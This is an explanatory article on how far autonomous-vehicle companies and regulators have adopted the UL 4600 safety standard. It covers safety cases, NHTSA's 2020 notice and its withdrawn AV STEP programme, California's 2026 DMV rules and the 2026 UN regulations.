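# Adoption of UL 4600 by autonomous-vehicle companies and regulators

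## What UL 4600 requires and what counts as adopting it

UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is a voluntary American safety standard for vehicles that drive without a human driver or supervisor. It covers cars, trucks, and mining and farming machines, and deals mainly with the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the driving. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body, published the first edition on 1 April 2020. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020) traces the project to a meeting in April 2018, a month after an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke at the meeting, and a standards manager at Underwriters Laboratories then began discussing a standard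 with him. Wagner's colleague Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, became its lead technical contributor.

Under UL 4600, an assessor examines the safety case, a set of documents in which the developer explains why the vehicle is safe enough to put on the road. The standard contains no test that a vehicle passes or fails, though people who know the UL mark from household appliances might expect one. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told the magazine. "We're standardizing the safety case." Adoption therefore happens mostly in companies' internal documents, and an outsider cannot tell by looking at a robotaxi whether its maker has used the standard.

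### What a safety case contains

Engineers used safety cases long before driverless cars existed. UL 4600 defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It takes this definition from a British defence standard (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). The argument breaks the goal, which is the claim the developer wants to establish, into smaller claims, and evidence supports the smallest ones. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe a safety case as a tree with the main goal at the root and the evidence under the lowest branches. A gap anywhere, such as weak test data or a forgotten sub-claim, can leave the main goal unsupported.

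Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxi detects pedestrians well enough to drive in a city centre. The argument might split this into four claims: the system detects people early enough for the car to stop; it still detects them in rain, in glare and when they are half hidden behind parked vans; it seldom detects people who are not there, because unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous; and the test data resemble the streets where the car will operate.

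*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the evidence that the 2019 voting draft of UL 4600 required for a claim about perception. The developer had to report at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses something real) and the false positive rate (how often it reports something that does not exist), and could add other measures. The draft did not prescribe how to run the tests.

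The developer also has to choose and defend numerical targets. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a demonstration safety case for an emergency braking system, though not a UL 4600 one, sets a false negative rate of at most 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres. That rate is less alarming than it sounds because a further target limits repeated misses. In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the software may not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. The images are taken at ten a second, so a miss that lasts one image delays detection by only a tenth of a second. SMIRK also only backs up a human driver, so the maker of a driverless car would have to justify its own, probably stricter, figures.

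UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the safety case after launch, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator ties a measurement from the vehicles to a threshold and to a claim in the safety case. The robotaxi company might track how often its cars brake late for someone on a crossing. If the rate passes the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to respond. Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses, from lowering speeds to grounding the fleet. A claim can also be false while every indicator attached to it stays within its threshold, so the standard does not let a company rely on crash counts alone. The company also needs leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, that give warning before anyone is hurt. According to Ratiu and colleagues, whether a developer can ever choose a sufficient set of indicators is an open problem.

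### Clauses, prompt elements and grades

Chapters 5 to 17 contain the substance of the standard. Their numbered clauses state requirements, and the prompt elements under those clauses are the specific matters that the safety case must or should address. The lists of prompt elements are long and sometimes unusual. Mobility Engineering Technology mentions lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on fresh black asphalt. Each prompt element is graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Ratiu and colleagues add a fifth label, "pitfall".

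Examples from Koopman and Widen's paper show how the grading works. Clause 16.1.1 makes it mandatory to include safety performance indicators in the safety case. Under the clause on software updates, a prompt element requires the developer to consider whether an update calls for new indicators. Metrics for the company's own safety culture are "highly recommended", as is adding up all the vehicle's risks into one total. That last grading is a little surprising, since it seems to leave room for a developer to conform without ever producing an overall risk figure for its vehicle.

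The grades run from binding to advisory, so a developer has the least freedom to depart from mandatory elements and the most freedom to skip recommended ones. Under the scope text of the current edition (UL, 2023), a vehicle need not cope with everything on the lists, but the developer must consider every prompt element and argue that the risk is acceptable anyway. Often the easiest way to do this is to narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to drive. The developer must then show that the exclusion is itself safe. If it excludes snow, for instance, unforecast snow can still fall mid-trip, so the safety case has to argue that the car can stop in its lane and that this will happen rarely enough for the added risk to be acceptable.

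### What the standard leaves out

A company can satisfy UL 4600 without meeting any fixed level of safety. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard does not set performance criteria, pass/fail criteria for safety, a benchmark for road testing (and so no minimum number of test miles), or an acceptable level of risk, and does not require any particular technology. For example, a developer can leave out lidar, the laser sensor that many robotaxis carry, if it can argue that the car is safe without it.

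The most consequential of these omissions is that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk. Under its definitions, as Koopman and Widen set them out, "safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case, which the developer writes. Two companies could therefore both conform while aiming at different levels of risk. Koopman responds that the standard lets developers choose how to make a vehicle safe but restricts how they explain that it is safe. This argument has some merit, because a weak target is easier to spot once someone has had to write it down and defend it, but that helps only if somebody with a reason to object can read the safety case. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

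UL 4600 also does not cover human supervision, including whether a safety driver in a prototype stays alert, whether a remote operator can steer safely, or whether ten seconds is enough warning for a person to take back the wheel. Much of what carmakers now sell as driver assistance depends on human supervision, so a firm that makes only such systems has little reason to conform, and its absence from a list of adopters means little.

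### How it fits with the ISO standards

Two international standards overlap with UL 4600. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from electrical and electronic faults, such as the robotaxi's camera losing power and the car missing a pedestrian. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has failed, from a system's limits or foreseeable misuse, such as low sun blinding a working camera. UL 4600 is broader than both and covers the whole safety argument, including maintenance, support services and what the car does when it is outside its operational design domain. It also counts damage to property and the environment as losses, while ISO 26262 considers only harm to people.

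A developer can support its UL 4600 safety case with work done under either ISO standard, but UL 4600 requires neither. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly uses UL 4600 for the overarching safety case and a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, for verifying and validating the ADS. ISO has since replaced that report with ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems, which companies use alongside UL 4600 or instead of it.

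A company can write a thorough safety case without using UL 4600, or while using only part of it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on structuring safety arguments for automated vehicles, uses UL 4600 for criteria to judge whether a safety case is acceptable and other publications for tools and structure. Widespread use of safety cases is therefore poor evidence that UL 4600 has been widely adopted.

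### Editions, and the two ULs

The standard has had three editions. The second, published on 15 March 2022, revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors and assessment, and renamed "self-audit" to "self-assessment", according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). The third, published on 17 March 2023, added trucks, mainly through trucking examples, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains. The third edition still appears to be current. The American National Standards Institute's web store listed it, as UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent version in June 2026, and the publisher's page on autonomous vehicles mentioned no successor that November. In 2020 UL expected to update the standard about once a year.

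Two organizations share the name "UL", which causes some confusion. UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit successor to Underwriters Laboratories in this work, publishes UL 4600. UL Solutions, a for-profit company, sells services such as assessment and training. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, distinguishes the two under their older names. The publisher sells copies of the standard but no conformance services, and a developer can claim conformance without hiring UL Solutions or any other outside firm. The publisher also stays out of certification decisions; under its *Style Manual for UL and ULC Standards* (2025), the organization that certifies a product determines how to apply the requirements. Sending engineers to a course such as UL's *Autonomy safety training for engineers developing self-driving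 technology*, which covers the standard chapter by chapter, shows nothing about a company's safety case.

### How a company establishes conformance

Conformance requires a self-assessment followed by an independent assessment. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. Koopman describes the independent assessor's job as mainly auditing whether the safety case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its support, so the deeper technical judgement rests with the company's own people.

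The independent assessor may be an employee of the company. Koopman encourages developers to bring in an outside body such as TÜV, Intertek or Lloyd's Register, but the standard does not require this. The assessor's report states how far the safety case meets the requirements but does not describe its contents. The assessment does not produce a certificate, and the company need not announce the result. When the assessor signs off, Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room." The developer also has no duty to show the safety case to the public or to any third party.

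All this makes adoption hard to count. A search of public statements will miss a company that conformed without announcing it, and a careless count will include one that says UL 4600 "informs" its approach after borrowing a few prompt elements. Even the publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, is vague. It writes on its page *Autonomous Vehicles* that manufacturers and taxi companies have worked to create safety cases using the processes and elements of UL 4600, but it does not name one that conforms.

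### A scale of adoption

Because "adoption" can mean so many things, it helps to sort the evidence by what somebody has actually done or said.

| Level | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A company or public body mentions UL 4600 in a report, notice or list of standards | Whether anyone has used it |
| Stated alignment | A company says that its work follows or draws on UL 4600 | Which requirements it meets |
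| Declared conformance | A company says that it meets the requirements | Whether anyone outside the company has checked |
| Conformance confirmed by a third party | An outside organization has assessed the safety case and says that it conforms | What level of risk the company accepted |
| Legal requirement | A law, regulation or permit condition obliges companies to conform to UL 4600 | How closely the authority checks |

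The first four levels describe progressively stronger evidence about a company, although public bodies can also cite the standard, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, did in a 2020 notice. The fifth level, a legal requirement, describes what a government has done. It need not imply the fourth level, because a law could accept a company's own declaration. A law that requires a safety case but not UL 4600 does not reach the fifth level, even if the resulting documents look similar.

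The wording of a claim matters most for distinguishing the second level, stated alignment, from the third, declared conformance. "Aligned with", "guided by" and "consistent with" all count as stated alignment. Only a statement that the company meets the standard counts as declared conformance, because it implies that both the self-assessment and the independent assessment have been done. Ideally the statement also names the edition, since the standard lets a company claim conformance to an older edition for a reasonable period after a new one appears.

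Having a seat on the panel that approved UL 4600 does not count as adopting it. Members voted on whether the text was fit to publish, and a vote in favour did not commit their employers to using it. The 31 experts on the original panel came from organizations that included Aurora, Argo AI, Intel, Nissan and Uber's self-driving unit, and such organizations sometimes appear as adopters in lists of supporters. The panel also included people from the Center for Auto Safety, Liberty Mutual Insurance and the US Department of Transportation, none of which has a driverless car that would need a safety case.

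## How US federal regulators have treated UL 4600 since 2020

No US federal rule requires companies to conform to UL 4600. NHTSA discussed the standard in a December 2020 notice and cited it in another in January 2025, so the federal government is still at the first level of the scale, citation. It has not gone further partly because the law under which NHTSA writes vehicle standards suits brakes and airbags better than arguments about software. Carmakers also wanted process standards to stay voluntary, and few companies showed interest in the one federal programme that would have checked conformance.

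### The notice of December 2020

NHTSA published its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* on 3 December 2020, eight months after the first edition of UL 4600. It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment that an agency issues before drafting a rule, so it imposed no requirements. NHTSA's earlier notices on driverless vehicles had mostly concerned vehicle design, such as whether a delivery truck with no room for occupants needs advanced airbags. In the 2020 notice, the agency asked how to judge the driving itself, which it divided into sensing, perception, planning and control.

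NHTSA sorted the available tools into engineering measures and process measures. Engineering measures are tests of a finished vehicle, with metrics and thresholds. Process measures govern how a company finds and reduces risks while designing the vehicle, and NHTSA put UL 4600 in this group along with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The agency viewed process measures in general favorably because they help with rare "edge" cases and with reliability over a vehicle's whole life, both of which are hard to verify by testing a finished vehicle once.

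NHTSA's one-paragraph description of UL 4600 is oddly guarded. It called the standard a "draft", although it gave 1 April 2020 as the release date of the latest version. The agency may have been working from older material, since one of its sources was Koopman's June 2019 overview of the draft. NHTSA was also cautious about the content, writing that the argument in a safety case "is claimed to describe" why the developer thinks it has met its goal. But it did credit UL 4600 with one advantage over the two ISO standards, which was that it was written primarily for ADS.

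NHTSA then asked how it could adopt any of the three standards, "either modified or as-is", into a mechanism for considering an ADS's minimum performance or a minimum risk threshold. Adopting UL 4600 as-is would not have been enough, because the standard leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer, and NHTSA would still have had to decide which levels to accept.

NHTSA also raised two milder options in the notice, neither of which depended on UL 4600. It could issue guidance encouraging manufacturers to write safety cases, or have them disclose some or all of a safety case to the agency or the public.

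### Why UL 4600 fits poorly into a federal vehicle standard

NHTSA's main binding tool is the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS). By law, an FMVSS must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. A federal appeals court held in 1972 that "objective" means that repeatable measurements can determine compliance. An FMVSS must also set a minimum level of performance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against these standards without prior approval from NHTSA, which can later buy a vehicle anonymously, test it and order a recall if it fails.

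The brake standard, FMVSS No. 135, is an example. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a parking brake must hold the vehicle still for five minutes on a 20 percent grade, facing either way. Because the requirement is this specific, two laboratories that test the same car should get the same result.

UL 4600 is hard to write in that form because two competent assessors could read the same argument about detecting pedestrians in glare and disagree about whether the evidence is good enough. NHTSA could objectively check whether a company holds a favourable report from an independent assessor, but that would be a check of the company's paperwork, and the statute defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for vehicle or equipment performance.

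NHTSA considered a driving test, which would be easier to fit into an FMVSS than a process standard. It suggested that a future standard might need to include an obstacle course, but that this would probably not be sufficient because no course comes close to the variety of situations on real roads. Such tests would miss much of what makes an ADS safe or unsafe, and the process standards that cover more of it do not fit into an FMVSS. NHTSA partly acknowledged this problem when it wrote that traditional FMVSS may not suit some critical issues in perception, planning and control.

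NHTSA was also wary because it had regulated too early before. In the 1970s it required heavy trucks with air brakes to stop in much shorter distances without locking their wheels, which in effect forced manufacturers to fit antilock computers to every axle. The computers proved unreliable, with reported failure rates well over 50%, and some trucks lost their brakes entirely. An appeals court struck down the requirements in 1978. NHTSA later waited for electronic stability control to mature before proposing a standard, by which time 29% of model-year 2006 vehicles had it. In 2020 the agency concluded that an FMVSS for ADS competence would be premature.

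The truck-brake episode is a good reason for caution about performance standards, but a weaker one for caution about a process standard such as UL 4600. The stronger obstacle is legal, because an FMVSS must meet strict requirements. Guidance would not have to meet them, but companies are free to ignore it.

### The comments on requiring conformance

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety; Extension of Comment Period* (2021) moved the comment deadline from 1 February to 1 April 2021. UL (2021) made the clearest call for conformance, proposing a federal framework in which developers would conform to agreed standards such as ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. They would also have to pass simulation tests, a limited obstacle course and a drive in real traffic, comparable to the test for a human driving licence. NHTSA would review the results and let a company expand its fleet as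 it built up a safe record. UL argued that government and industry should set up such a framework before serious accidents forced them to.

UL had a commercial interest in this. The letter came from the business side of the organization and recommended using independent third parties for testing and other services of the kind UL sells. UL also acknowledged that nobody could yet fully and accurately quantify risk at the level of the whole vehicle, and that the validation criteria in both ISO 21448 and UL 4600 needed more mathematical research.

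Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, asked for less in his *Proposal for putting the "Safety" back in the "S" of NHTSA* (2021), a summary of his comment. He wanted NHTSA to encourage conformance and require disclosure of it. Every company with a highly automated vehicle on public roads would have to state which safety standards the vehicle conforms to, or that it conforms to none. The only exception would be test vehicles under the immediate control of a qualified safety driver. He wanted to rule out phrases such as "approaches inspired by" a standard. A company that had only stated its alignment with the standard would therefore have had to declare conformance or admit that it could not.

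This modest request would have removed much of the uncertainty about who uses UL 4600. Companies would have given up little confidentiality, since they could have kept the safety cases themselves private. Koopman added that NHTSA should move in the longer term from relying on tests to relying on safety cases, with tests as one part of the evidence. He also thought the agency needed many more staff who understood software, which would be important for reviewing safety cases critically.

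The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), whose members make nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, opposed any requirement of this kind. It accepted UL 4600 as one possible process measure but wanted developers to be free to choose measures that suited their own methods, such as ISO/TR 4804 or an industry consortium's best practices. It said process measures should enter federal policy only through voluntary channels, such as guidance and the safety self-assessments that nearly 30 developers had already published. If regulation later became necessary, the Alliance wanted objective tests of how the whole vehicle behaves. UL also wanted NHTSA to focus on the whole vehicle, arguing that a car with weaker sensors and better perception software may be safer than one that barely passes a separate test for each.

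The Alliance based its legal argument on self-certification, saying that NHTSA could require reporting only in connection with an exemption, a pilot programme or an investigation. That limit would rule out both Koopman's disclosure rule and a duty to conform. NHTSA has since required companies to report crashes under a standing general order, so it evidently interprets its authority to require reporting more broadly than the Alliance did. However, the power to require crash reports does not prove that NHTSA could require statements about standards.

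Two other groups argued against prescriptive rules. In its *Comments on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Framework*, the Reason Foundation advised the agency not to invent technical standards, but found that none of the three industry standards was sufficient to support a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard for automated driving systems. SAFE, an energy-security group, thought NHTSA could influence how safety standards are set but should not define how companies meet their safety goals.

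Not all companies opposed federal review of safety cases. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) lists the robotaxi company Waymo among those who had urged the agency to collect and review them, along with New York City and the Center for Auto Safety (2021), a consumer group that wanted the agency to stop being a "bystander". Seeking review of safety cases is not the same as asking for UL 4600.

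Koopman answered the industry's objections in *Debunking AV Industry Positions* in October 2021. Companies had complained that the existing standards were an imperfect fit, that no single one covered the whole vehicle, and that following them would stop developers from doing more for safety. He replied that ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 all leave significant flexibility and work together. On UL 4600, his argument is more convincing than the companies', because it is difficult to see how so permissive a standard could prevent a developer from building a safer car. The objections about legal authority and about what conformance would prove are harder to answer.

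### AV STEP

NHTSA came closer to using the standard in its next proposal, AV STEP, on 15 January 2025. This was a voluntary programme in which companies would submit their ADS vehicles for federal review and report regularly on their performance. It would also have offered a new route to exemptions for vehicles that do not meet every FMVSS. Admission would have meant that a company had shown sound engineering processes and adequate resources, but NHTSA stressed that admission would not have been an assurance of the vehicle's safety.

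Each applicant would have needed a report from an independent assessor. The assessor would first have decided which industry standards were relevant to the vehicle, then rated the company's conformance to each as full, partial or none. Where a company fell short, the assessor would have examined its reasons and the possible effects on safety. The assessor would also have judged whether, overall, the company used standards responsibly in developing and operating the vehicle.

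AV STEP would not have excluded a robotaxi company for basing its safety case on its own framework instead of UL 4600. But if the assessor skipped UL 4600 for that reason, the assessor would have been expected to evaluate the company's framework and explain how it compared with UL 4600. If a company had already paid for an independent assessment against UL 4600, the new assessor could have relied on it after checking that it still applied. Both provisions would have given companies a mild incentive to take the standard seriously.

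The assessor would also have reviewed the safety case itself, including nine aspects that NHTSA considered basic:

- how the company identifies risks
- how it manages them
- how it maintains or improves safety over time
- its safety performance indicators and their thresholds
- compliance with traffic law
- what happens when the ADS needs a fallback or human assistance
- human factors
- crash avoidance
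- whether the software tools used to evaluate the ADS are accurate

Several of these overlap with UL 4600, most obviously the performance indicators, so a company with a good UL 4600 safety case would already have done some of the work. The standard appears in this discussion only in a footnote, as an example of a standardized framework. The footnote cites the March 2022 edition, which UL had replaced almost two years before the proposal came out.

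NHTSA did not prescribe UL 4600 or any other standard because no standardized framework for ADS safety cases had yet been "universally adopted" and because it preferred to let different approaches develop. It also found that ADS standards in general were still changing and that some overlapped or conflicted. The lack of universal adoption is a somewhat circular reason, since companies have less incentive to adopt a voluntary standard when no regulator asks for it. But it was a fair description of the industry, and requiring one framework in 2025 would have favoured the companies that already used it.

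NHTSA was stricter than UL 4600 on assessor independence. It would have barred in-house assessors, whom the standard allows, along with assessors who had a financial stake in the applicant or whose fee depended on the outcome. Applicants would also have had to disclose other assessments they had begun, so that they could not quietly replace a critical assessor with a friendlier one.

### The withdrawal of AV STEP

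NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026. In its official summary, the agency attributes the decision to a reevaluation of the proposal, the comments received and progress on other ADS initiatives. According to Crowell & Moring's account of the notice, NHTSA had wanted to oversee a substantial volume of ADS operations, but the comments convinced it that participation would be "minimal". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that for most potential applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits, and another industry group, the ACES Mobility Coalition, made much the same complaint. The National Safety Council also objected, but it wanted the programme to be mandatory. Commenters also disagreed about the balance between federal and state oversight, and some had concerns about the independent assessor.

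None of these reasons concerns the merits of UL 4600. The dispute over the assessor matters most for the standard's adoption, because the assessor's report would have given NHTSA outside ratings of how well the companies that joined conformed to it.

The proposal also gave companies little reason to volunteer for extra scrutiny if their driverless cars met every FMVSS, and better drafting might not have changed that. Subject to state law, companies can generally put such cars on the road without NHTSA's approval. The most likely applicants were companies that needed exemptions, but NHTSA streamlined its ordinary exemption process in June 2025, which probably made AV STEP less appealing to them as well.

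### Exemptions, new rules and Congress

Exemptions still give NHTSA some leverage over companies whose vehicles do not meet every FMVSS. According to the Reason Foundation, a manufacturer applying under the ordinary procedure, Part 555, must show that an exemption is in the public interest and, in most cases, that the vehicle would be at least as safe as one that complies. Conformance to UL 4600 might support such an application but would not settle it. As of 2021, the law limited these exemptions to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year, for two years at a time, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation.

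NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, which lets it impose duties on the exempt company that it does not impose on others. For example, in February 2020, before UL 4600 was published, it granted an exemption to Nuro, a maker of small delivery vehicles with no occupants. It required crash reports and periodic reports and set terms on cybersecurity.

NHTSA may lose some of that leverage as it removes requirements that assume a human driver. Its proposal for FMVSS No. 135 would let vehicles without manual controls omit the brake pedal but would not change the required stopping distances. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports further planned changes to the standards on rear visibility, stability control and occupant protection. Once these changes are final, fewer driverless vehicles will need an exemption, and NHTSA will have fewer chances to ask for a safety case in return.

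NHTSA also announced a rulemaking on ADS performance in March 2026, and Transport Topics reported in June 2026 that the agency was developing broader rules for autonomous systems. Any resulting FMVSS will need objective requirements and repeatable tests, like any other FMVSS. As recently as January 2025, NHTSA believed that the data, methods and metrics needed to set minimum standards for ADS performance did not yet exist. The United States has voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving, but that vote does not relax the statutory conditions for an FMVSS.

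Congress could relax them, because it wrote them. It could also create a separate duty to prepare a safety case, which would not have to be an FMVSS and would not by itself make UL 4600 mandatory. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, presented to a House subcommittee in July 2023, Koopman (2023) argued for conformance, saying that following the industry's own standardized best practices was the only viable way to get safety.

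## Safety-case rules in US states, other countries and the United Nations

California has gone further than the federal government. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalized on 28 April 2026, a company must describe its safety case to the DMV before it can test or deploy automated vehicles on public roads. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules for ADS that also rely on safety cases. However, California does not require companies to use UL 4600 to build their safety cases, and the UN rules have their own framework.

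### How California defines a safety case

California DMV's rules, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a company's engineering has kept its ADS from posing an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". UL Standards & Engagement similarly says that a safety case gives a "compelling, comprehensive and valid claim" that a product is safe for a particular application. The similar wording does not prove that California borrowed from UL 4600, which took its own definition from elsewhere.

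Under UL 4600 the developer sets the acceptable level of risk, but in California the DMV decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The law firm Covington points out that California's rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so a company cannot know in advance how strong its argument has to be.

Applicants must describe their evidence in five areas: functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover the first two, but the provisions on safety cases don't mention either standard or UL 4600. Companies must follow "relevant standards and best practices" and can choose which ones. The definitions mention SAE J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation, but the DMV uses it to determine which vehicles the rules cover.

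The description must also address 14 "core safety information elements", which range from the vehicle's intended use to its maintenance and the company's response to a crash. For driverless vehicles, for example, the company must give the average and maximum delay in communication with remote assistants and explain how it tested that operations can cope with those delays. The company must also describe its safety management system (the policies and routines it uses to find and control risks) and include examples of incidents that the system caught. If an element does not apply, the company must justify leaving it out, much as a developer using UL 4600 must consider every prompt element.

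A company with a good UL 4600 safety case would already have much of this material. According to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, the first edition's topics included incident response, cybersecurity and the validation of machine learning. California requires a safety case even for testing with a safety driver at the wheel, but UL 4600 does not cover whether that driver stays alert. A safety case limited to the standard's requirements would therefore omit the main safeguard in such testing.

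### Why California did not choose UL 4600

The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) identifies the 14 elements as best practices from another industry document, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's AVSC-D-02-2024.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the agency's wider choice. The DMV found that no single overarching safety standard exists for ADS and that companies can take several recognized approaches, so it wanted each company to explain the standards and methods it had used. NHTSA had given a similar reason for not prescribing a framework in AV STEP. UL 4600 is arguably such an overarching standard, but California would still have needed its own test of unreasonable risk.

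Commenters cited UL 4600 to argue that the DMV should require less of companies. Covington reports that they thought the DMV's requirement went further than industry definitions of a safety case, such as the one in UL 4600, and that the DMV rejected the objection. The comparison is a little unfair to the DMV, because a definition is naturally shorter than a list of required contents, and UL 4600's own lists of prompt elements are much longer than California's 14 items.

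The California DMV softened other parts of its proposal. Its April 2025 draft required a completed safety case, but the final rules require a "comprehensive description" of one. The DMV reasoned that a company keeps refining its safety case throughout the life of the system, and that the full evidence may be long and highly technical. These reasons are sensible, but a reviewer who sees only a description of the evidence will find it harder to spot a weak test or a missing sub-claim.

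The draft definition also included safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 requires, but the adopted definition does not mention them. The California DMV did tell Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, that applicants for deployment must support their descriptions with "safety metrics". It also collects reports on crashes, system failures and vehicles stranded in traffic, but unlike UL 4600's indicators, these reports are not tied to particular claims in the safety case. In 2025 the DMV planned to consult the safety case when it evaluated incidents, which could partly make up for this.

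### Who reviews the safety case in California

The DMV has ten business days to tell an applicant whether its documents are complete, and then reviews their substance. It may consult outside experts, who must sign confidentiality agreements. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected to this part of the revised draft in its *New Public Comment Letter on revised AV Rules*, saying that the DMV had not publicly defined how it would select and qualify outside reviewers. The adopted provision on safety cases sets no criteria for them either.

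The DMV's review is more independent than a UL 4600 assessment, because the UL 4600 assessor may work for the developer. However, the assessor examines the safety case itself, while the DMV may see only a summary of the argument and evidence. The two reviews could complement each other, but the provisions on safety cases give no special weight to a favourable UL 4600 assessment.

California, too, requires more than a safety case. According to Covington, a company needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can commercially deploy a driverless car or other light vehicle, and at least a million for a heavy one. Aurora argued that mileage does not reliably show whether an ADS can drive safely in its intended conditions, and that the safety case is better evidence. Kodiak, another trucking developer, called the thresholds arbitrary. Aurora, Kodiak and the delivery firm Gatik also wanted the DMV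 to use safety cases to decide where trucks can drive, instead of restricting them on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less.

The California DMV kept the mileage thresholds and, with some exceptions, the road restriction, because it wanted enough data from real roads to compare with the claims in each safety case. That seems wise, since the company writes the safety case and has an incentive to present its vehicle favourably. The trucking companies' comments show that developers can be enthusiastic about safety cases when the alternative is a fixed limit, but they are not evidence that those companies use UL 4600.

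The new rules could help the DMV find out which companies use UL 4600, since applicants are supposed to explain which standards they applied. The public may not find out, because companies can protect trade secrets and other confidential business information in their applications. Koopman's 2021 proposal to NHTSA would have made public which companies use the standard.

Covington notes that the California Teamsters, a union, have vowed to challenge the rules in court and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn them. The firm thinks the rules may influence those elsewhere in the country if they survive.

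### The two UN texts

The UN rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common technical requirements for vehicles. The forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

One of the two texts is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before manufacturers sell them. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Countries put this kind of regulation into effect through national rules.

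Both texts depend heavily on how a company manages safety. The manufacturer must have a safety management system that covers the ADS from development to retirement, and UN News (2026) reports that auditors must examine it. The audit focuses on the organization more than the vehicle. For example, an auditor might check whether a report of late braking reaches the engineers who can fix it, and whether anyone confirms that the fix worked.

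The manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that the ADS can safely perform the entire driving task. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the supporting validation as a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing. Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. A simulator can repeat a rare event, such as a child running out from behind a van, thousands of times, but the results are useful only if the simulator resembles reality. The manufacturer must therefore show that its test environments, including virtual tools, meet credibility criteria.

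Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report on their safety. This duty matters because the rules contain relatively few fixed tests. In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, explained that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

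### How the rules compare with UL 4600

Like UL 4600, the UN approach relies on an argument about the whole system and requires checks after launch. The two differ mainly in who decides whether the argument is good enough and what else the company must provide.

| | UL 4600 | California's rules | UN rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Condition for testing and deployment permits | Condition for approval under the UN Regulation; national rules give effect to the global technical regulation |
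| Safety goal | Acceptable risk, as the developer defines it | No unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk |
| Reviewer | Independent assessor, who may be an employee | The DMV, with outside experts if it wants them | An approval authority, under the UN Regulation |
| Testing | No fixed tests or mileage | Minimum test mileage | Virtual, track and real-world tests, with less reliance on pass/fail criteria |
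| Safety management | Safety culture metrics "highly recommended" | Company describes its safety management system | Audited safety management system |
| After launch | Indicators tied to claims in the safety case | Reports on crashes, system failures and stranded vehicles | Monitoring and reporting |

UL Standards & Engagement has acknowledged that UL 4600 also contains no requirements for ethical decisions about when to release a product. A permit or type approval partly fills this gap, because the company can no longer decide alone.

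These similarities do not show that the UN drafters used UL 4600. The remarks on the drafts in the January and March 2026 session reports, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, do not mention the standard. This is only weak evidence that the drafters did not use it, since diplomats' remarks seldom mention technical references.

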